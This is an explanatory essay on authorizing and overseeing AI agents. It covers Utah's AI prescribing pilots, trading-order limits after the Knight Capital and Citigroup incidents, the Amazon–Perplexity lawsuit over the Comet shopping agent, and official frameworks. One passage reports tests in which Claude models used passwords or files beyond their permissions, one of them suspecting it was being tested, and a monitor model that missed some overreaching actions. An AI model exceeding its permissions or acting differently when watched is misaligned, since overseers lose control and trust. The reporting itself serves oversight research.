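On 5 October 2026, Utah started a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them. After that, they check only a weekly sample.

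Utah can allow this because its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may relax state rules for a single company. The Utah Department of Commerce says such agreements temporarily remove barriers while the state monitors the results, and are not endorsements of the technology. The state had already made one with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes the state's licensing division as a party, and Doctronic's authority ends after 12 months unless the state extends it.

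According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before Doctronic's AI may renew prescriptions in that class on its own, and they check about 10 percent at random after that. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist, told Drug Topics (2026) that letting an AI authorize renewals "would not be prudent", especially in mental health care. Renewals take some judgment, because a patient on antidepressants may have become worse since a doctor chose the drug.

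Nolla's AI makes a harder decision because it picks a drug the patient may never have used, but the list keeps the possible harm small. However badly the AI misjudges a case, it cannot prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that causes severe birth defects. This limit protects every patient from the first onward, even if no reviewer notices a mistake.

### What 100 reviews can detect

The reviews are supposed to find errors that the list allows, such as a cream that is too strong for someone's skin. Suppose the AI makes a certain error in a share *p* of cases, at random. The chance that *n* reviewed cases contain no example of it is:

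(1 − *p*)^*n*

| How often the AI makes the error | Chance of no example in 100 cases | Chance of no example in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

A hundred correct prescriptions are good evidence that the AI makes errors in no more than about 3 percent of cases, but they are almost no evidence about an error that harms one patient in a thousand. With five hundred correct prescriptions, the 3 percent limit falls to about 0.6 percent.

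Errors that affect only some patients are easier to miss. Suppose 2 percent of patients have very dark skin, and the AI chooses wrongly for one in five of them. Those errors make up only 0.4 percent of all cases. There is a 67 percent chance that the first 100 cases contain none of these errors, and a 13 percent chance that the first 500 contain none. Utah could detect such a problem much sooner by having physicians review 100 patients from each group.

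These figures also hold only if the physician recognizes every error. If errors affect 1 percent of patients and the physician notices only half of them, the chance of finding none in 100 cases rises from 37 to 61 percent. A physician who sees only the patient's answers and the AI's choice is in much the same position as the loan clerks in the experiments on human review. Neither the physician nor the AI will learn about an allergy the patient forgot to mention, and a bad reaction may appear weeks after the review.

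The timing of the review matters too. During the first 100 cases, a physician can stop a wrong prescription before the patient gets it. Over the next 400, at an error rate of 1 percent, about four patients would get the wrong treatment before anybody checks.

A weekly sample is mainly useful for noticing that the AI has changed, for example after a software update. Suppose it writes 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20. If an update causes an error in 1 percent of cases, a week's sample has an 82 percent chance of containing no errors. It would take more than five weeks on average to find one, and by then about 11 patients would have received a wrong prescription. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, particularly if the alternative is waiting months for a dermatologist, but it would not be acceptable for blood thinners.

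Even if the AI's error rate is low, Utah would need to compare it with how often doctors choose the wrong acne treatment for similar patients before deciding whether the AI should keep its permission. The review stages don't measure the doctors' error rate.

### Limits on trading orders

Computers have traded stocks for decades without a person approving each order. Some American brokers once let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no checks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended that in 2010 with the market access rule. A broker's systems must now check each order before it reaches the exchange and reject any that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker must control these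 checks itself, so customers cannot switch them off, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

The EU's more detailed version has applied since January 2018. A trading firm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. It needs a "kill functionality" that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and its monitoring must raise an alarm within five seconds of a problem. After a trading strategy has run a preset number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on.

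Neither rule restricts the data used to train the trading software or requires anyone to explain why it placed a buy order. An inspector can test the controls by sending an order that is far too large and seeing whether they stop it.

The American rule was already in force when Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock traders, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order servers, but a technician forgot the eighth. The new program reused a setting that, on the forgotten server, switched on an old function called Power Peg. Power Peg split customers' orders into smaller ones, but the counter that should have stopped it when an order was complete no longer worked, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

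The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the market access rule. It found that the account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. The firm ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others. Knight needed a limit on the running total, because each of Power Peg's orders was too small to be stopped by a limit on single orders.

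It also lacked a good way to stop the faulty trading. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alarms. Once trading began, engineers suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which turned on Power Peg there as well. The New York Stock Exchange later canceled trades in only six of the stocks.

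In a later case, the controls partly worked. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares, typed the figure into the wrong field, and created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a program that sells large orders in pieces, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader canceled the order. Share prices across Europe fell briefly. British regulators, who had kept the EU's trading rules after Brexit, fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024, and Germany's regulator fined it about €13 million.

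Citigroup's system had also shown the trader 711 warnings in one pop-up window, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss all of them without scrolling down. A block that nobody could override would not have lost the bank any business that day, since no customer wants to sell $444 billion of shares in one morning.

### A shopping agent that Amazon does not want

A broker agrees to an exchange's rules before it trades there. Perplexity had no such agreement with Amazon when it released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to find and buy a product on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. The user's own browser then carries them out on Amazon's site.

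Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that its AI products were not allowed in the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to add a label to its traffic that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization.

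Amazon argues that an app that makes purchases for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares Comet to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants. It also complains that Comet's Assistant makes shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

Perplexity replies that the Assistant acts for the customer, who is allowed to use Amazon's site. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity told its users that their Amazon passwords stay on their own devices and that Amazon was more interested in "serving you ads" than in making shopping easier. Both companies have money at stake, since Amazon earns a great deal from advertisements that an agent can skip, and Perplexity wants to sell a product that depends on other companies' stores.

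The food delivery comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a delivery app is an intermediary between the restaurant and the diner, while a Comet user buys from Amazon through her own account. Perplexity's argument also has a gap, because a shop that lets a customer in can still turn away an assistant she sends in her place.

### Who enters the store

The district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court's view was that an agent may be acting illegally if it keeps accessing a website that has forbidden it, even with the user's permission.

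The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the order on 4 August. Its decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the judges held that the Assistant is a tool. They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with it, because only the user's browser had contacted Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges did not think Perplexity had accessed the computers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. They rejected the claim under Californian law for the same reason.

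Amazon had relied on an older case, in which the company Power Ventures was liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook's site after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges thought that case did not settle the matter, because the court there had mostly discussed authorization and had assumed that Power Ventures gained access. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. EFF, a digital rights group whose brief the court praised for clearly explaining how Comet works, welcomed the ruling because big companies often use the CFAA to threaten the makers of helpful tools.

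The court held that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers, so it never had to decide whether a user's permission overrides an owner's refusal. The judges wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. An agent that runs on its provider's servers and contacts Amazon from there could get a different result, even if it buys the same lamp for the same customer. That distinction is odd for anyone concerned with the purchase, but it follows from a law about entering computers.

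Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the Assistant acts under Perplexity's control, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Comet may shop on Amazon while the case continues in the district court.

Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service, which may prove more effective than a hacking claim. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, a company that persuaded the Ninth Circuit that copying public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking. LinkedIn then won on its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorized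 agents violate its customer terms. Amazon also filed a new complaint against Perplexity, alleging that the company had misled the appeals court and that Perplexity's own servers contradicted its statements. The August ruling rested on the facts then before the judges, so new facts about how Comet works could change the outcome.

The contract approach shifts some of the risk to customers. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. Amazon probably won't want to sue its own customers, but it could close their accounts. More broadly, Goldman warns that people could break the law without knowing it if every website can set binding conditions on how they visit, but that websites would lose a defense against hostile software if none can.

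### The parts of an authorization

Each of these disputes was about something a good authorization would have settled beforehand. The table lists the parts of such an authorization and applies them to the Milan trip, for which the agent in Lyon booked a non-refundable €1,900 hotel stay for the wrong week.

| Part | What happened in the three fields | For the trip to Milan |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: which system is acting | Amazon could not easily tell the Assistant from a human shopper | The agent tells the hotel that it is software, and which software |
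| Principal: whom it acts for | The judges had to work out whether Perplexity or its user had entered the site | The plumbing firm |
| Scope: what it may do | Utah's AI can choose only from a list of skin treatments | Book one room and one return train ticket |
| Limit: how much | Knight's $2 million limit did not stop any orders | €700 for everything together |
| Duration: until when | Doctronic's agreement runs for 12 months | Until Friday evening |
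| Approval for irreversible acts | Citigroup's trader could dismiss 711 warnings at once | The owner confirms the dates and price of anything non-refundable |
| Log: what it did | The SEC had to reconstruct 45 minutes of trading | Each booking, payment and approval, with the time |
| Revocation: how to stop it | Knight's engineers switched off the wrong software | One command ends the agent's access and blocks the card |

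The €700 limit would have stopped the €1,900 booking, as long as the bank, not the agent, enforced it. It would not have stopped a €600 booking for the wrong week. The approval step might have stopped that booking if the owner had looked at the dates.

Approval makes most sense for acts that are hard to undo. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate actions that are easy to reverse, such as saving a draft, from those that are hard to reverse, such as making a payment or filing a final form. They point out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who approved it, so a non-refundable booking is just as final after the owner clicks "yes". A company can often make an action reversible instead of asking for approval. The agent could hold a room for 24 hours before paying, or move old files to a folder that empties after a month instead of deleting them immediately.

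Safin and Balta also distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent always stops at a fixed step, from an escalation, where it stops only if it judges that it needs help. An agent that confidently makes a booking for the wrong week won't escalate, so a costly booking needs a checkpoint. Escalation suits cases nobody can list in advance, such as a customer's email that might be a joke or a threat to sue.

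An authorization like this one binds the owner, the agent's provider and perhaps her bank, but Amazon or the hotel can still refuse to deal with software. Identity is therefore the part that Amazon cares about most and Perplexity least. If agents had to identify themselves, a shop could turn them away, charge them or show them a page without advertisements. But a dominant shop could turn away every agent except its own, so legislators who required identification would need to decide when a shop may refuse an agent.

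The list would make it easier to assign blame. If the agent pays €1,900 despite a limit of €700, the fault lies with whoever was supposed to enforce the limit. The owner will find it hard to blame the provider if the agent books exactly what she approved.

### How often people click yes

An approval step protects the owner only if she sometimes refuses. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 percent of the agent's permission requests. That number alone is hard to interpret because most requests are harmless, such as those to run a test, and even a careful user would approve most of them. The 7 percent that users refuse could include every dangerous request or none of them. Anthropic could find out by adding a few requests that nobody should approve, much as a regulator could test loan clerks with false scores.

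People stop approving each step as they get used to an agent. McCain and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving steps in advance to watching the agent and intervening when needed. That works for code, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but not for a bank transfer.

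Software can take over some of the approvals. Anthropic added a mode in which a second model checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked. In the company's tests, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. This is better than a tired user who approves everything, and who would have missed all 52, but it does not replace a spending limit.

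In tests, recent agents exceed their permissions less often than slightly older ones. According to a November 2026 report by Help Net Security, Anthropic put its models in a sandbox (a closed environment) with deliberate gaps and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

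Anthropic designed these scenarios to tempt the models, so the agent in Lyon would probably break its limits on far fewer than 3 percent of ordinary days. But Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. A rate of 3 percent would also be high for a system with access to payments. A brokerage would fire a trader who ignored the position limit on one difficult day in 30, and it would not rely on the trader's good character to enforce the limit.

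### Official frameworks for agents

Governments have started to write guidance on these questions. The United States, Singapore and China have each approached them from a different side.

| | United States | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Concept paper on agent identity and authorization, from the standards institute NIST (February 2026) | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the regulator IMDA (January 2026) | Opinions on the use and development of agents, from the internet regulator and two other bodies (May 2026) |
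| Main subject | How to identify an agent and pass a person's authority on to it | What an organization should do before and while it uses agents | Building an agent industry, and dividing decisions between users and agents |
| Approval by a person | A technical problem for the planned standards work | At set checkpoints, especially before high-stakes or irreversible acts | Some decisions belong to the user alone, and others need the user's authorization |
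| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | A guide for officials and future standards |

NIST's work is the most technical. When an employee logs in to a company's systems, they use well-tested standards to establish who she is and what she may open. NIST wants to know whether the same standards could work for an agent that acts for her and then hands part of the job to another agent. If so, they would help to identify each agent and the person it acts for, log its actions and revoke its access. A hospital or bank would still have to decide which actions to allow.

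Singapore's framework would be the most useful of the three to the owner in Lyon. It advises organizations to give an agent only the tools and data it needs, to assign it an identity, and to name the people who answer for what it does. Because people get tired of approving requests, it also recommends checking whether their oversight still works. But the framework is mainly for organizations with staff to carry it out, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring it.

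The Chinese document sorts decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization, and those the agent may make alone. It also says users should be able to know about an agent's own decisions and have the final say. This is close to a legal version of the approval step. Its advantage over the Singaporean approach is that a provider could not move every decision into the last group just by changing its settings. However, regulators or standards bodies still have to decide which decisions belong in each group, and until they do, a company can't tell whether its agent may book a hotel without asking.

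None of the three gives a person harmed by an agent a new right to compensation. The trading rules are much stronger because they are binding, they require firms to enforce limits before sending an order, and regulators have fined firms that didn't. They are also easier to write because limits can be set on price and quantity, while an agent that answers email can do harm with one badly chosen sentence.

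### What the agent has already seen

Privacy advocates can object that all these controls apply too late. Suppose a Comet user limits the Assistant to one purchase of up to €30, requires it to get her approval first, and receives a perfect log. The Assistant may still take a screenshot of a page that shows her address and the pregnancy test she bought last week. According to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, encrypted screenshots or copies of the page go to Perplexity's servers, which delete the screenshots within 30 days. If she then declines the purchase, there is no action to limit, but Perplexity has still held the screenshot.

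Amazon (2025) made a version of this objection in its letter to Perplexity, complaining that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories, while it accepted no responsibility for keeping them secure. Perplexity's statement that passwords stay on the device partly answers this complaint, but doesn't address shopping histories. Amazon is not a neutral defender of privacy, since it keeps those histories for years and uses them to sell advertising. Two companies now see the customer's purchases, and neither the CFAA ruling nor Amazon's terms of service was meant to protect her from both.

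The same is true in the other fields. Utah's list restricts which creams the AI may prescribe, but health privacy law, not the list, governs what Nolla Health may learn from patients' medical details. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar gap in the AI Act, which they say does not adequately address agents carrying personal data between different parts of someone's life.

Defenders of action rules can reply that an authorization may cover reading as well as acting. Safin and Balta count both a system's tools and the information it can see as part of its reach. The user could let the Assistant see product pages but not her order history, and the browser could black out her address before taking a screenshot. Such limits would be input rules inside an authorization, and they are probably the best available compromise. They would not control what Perplexity does with the screenshots it receives,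 so the user would still need a rule on how long the company may keep them and whether it may use them for anything else.

The log can be short for the same reason. An entry showing that the agent bought a lamp for €24, and that the owner approved the purchase at 9:14, is enough to check whether the agent stayed within its limits. Finding out why it chose that lamp, though, may require a record of every page it looked at.
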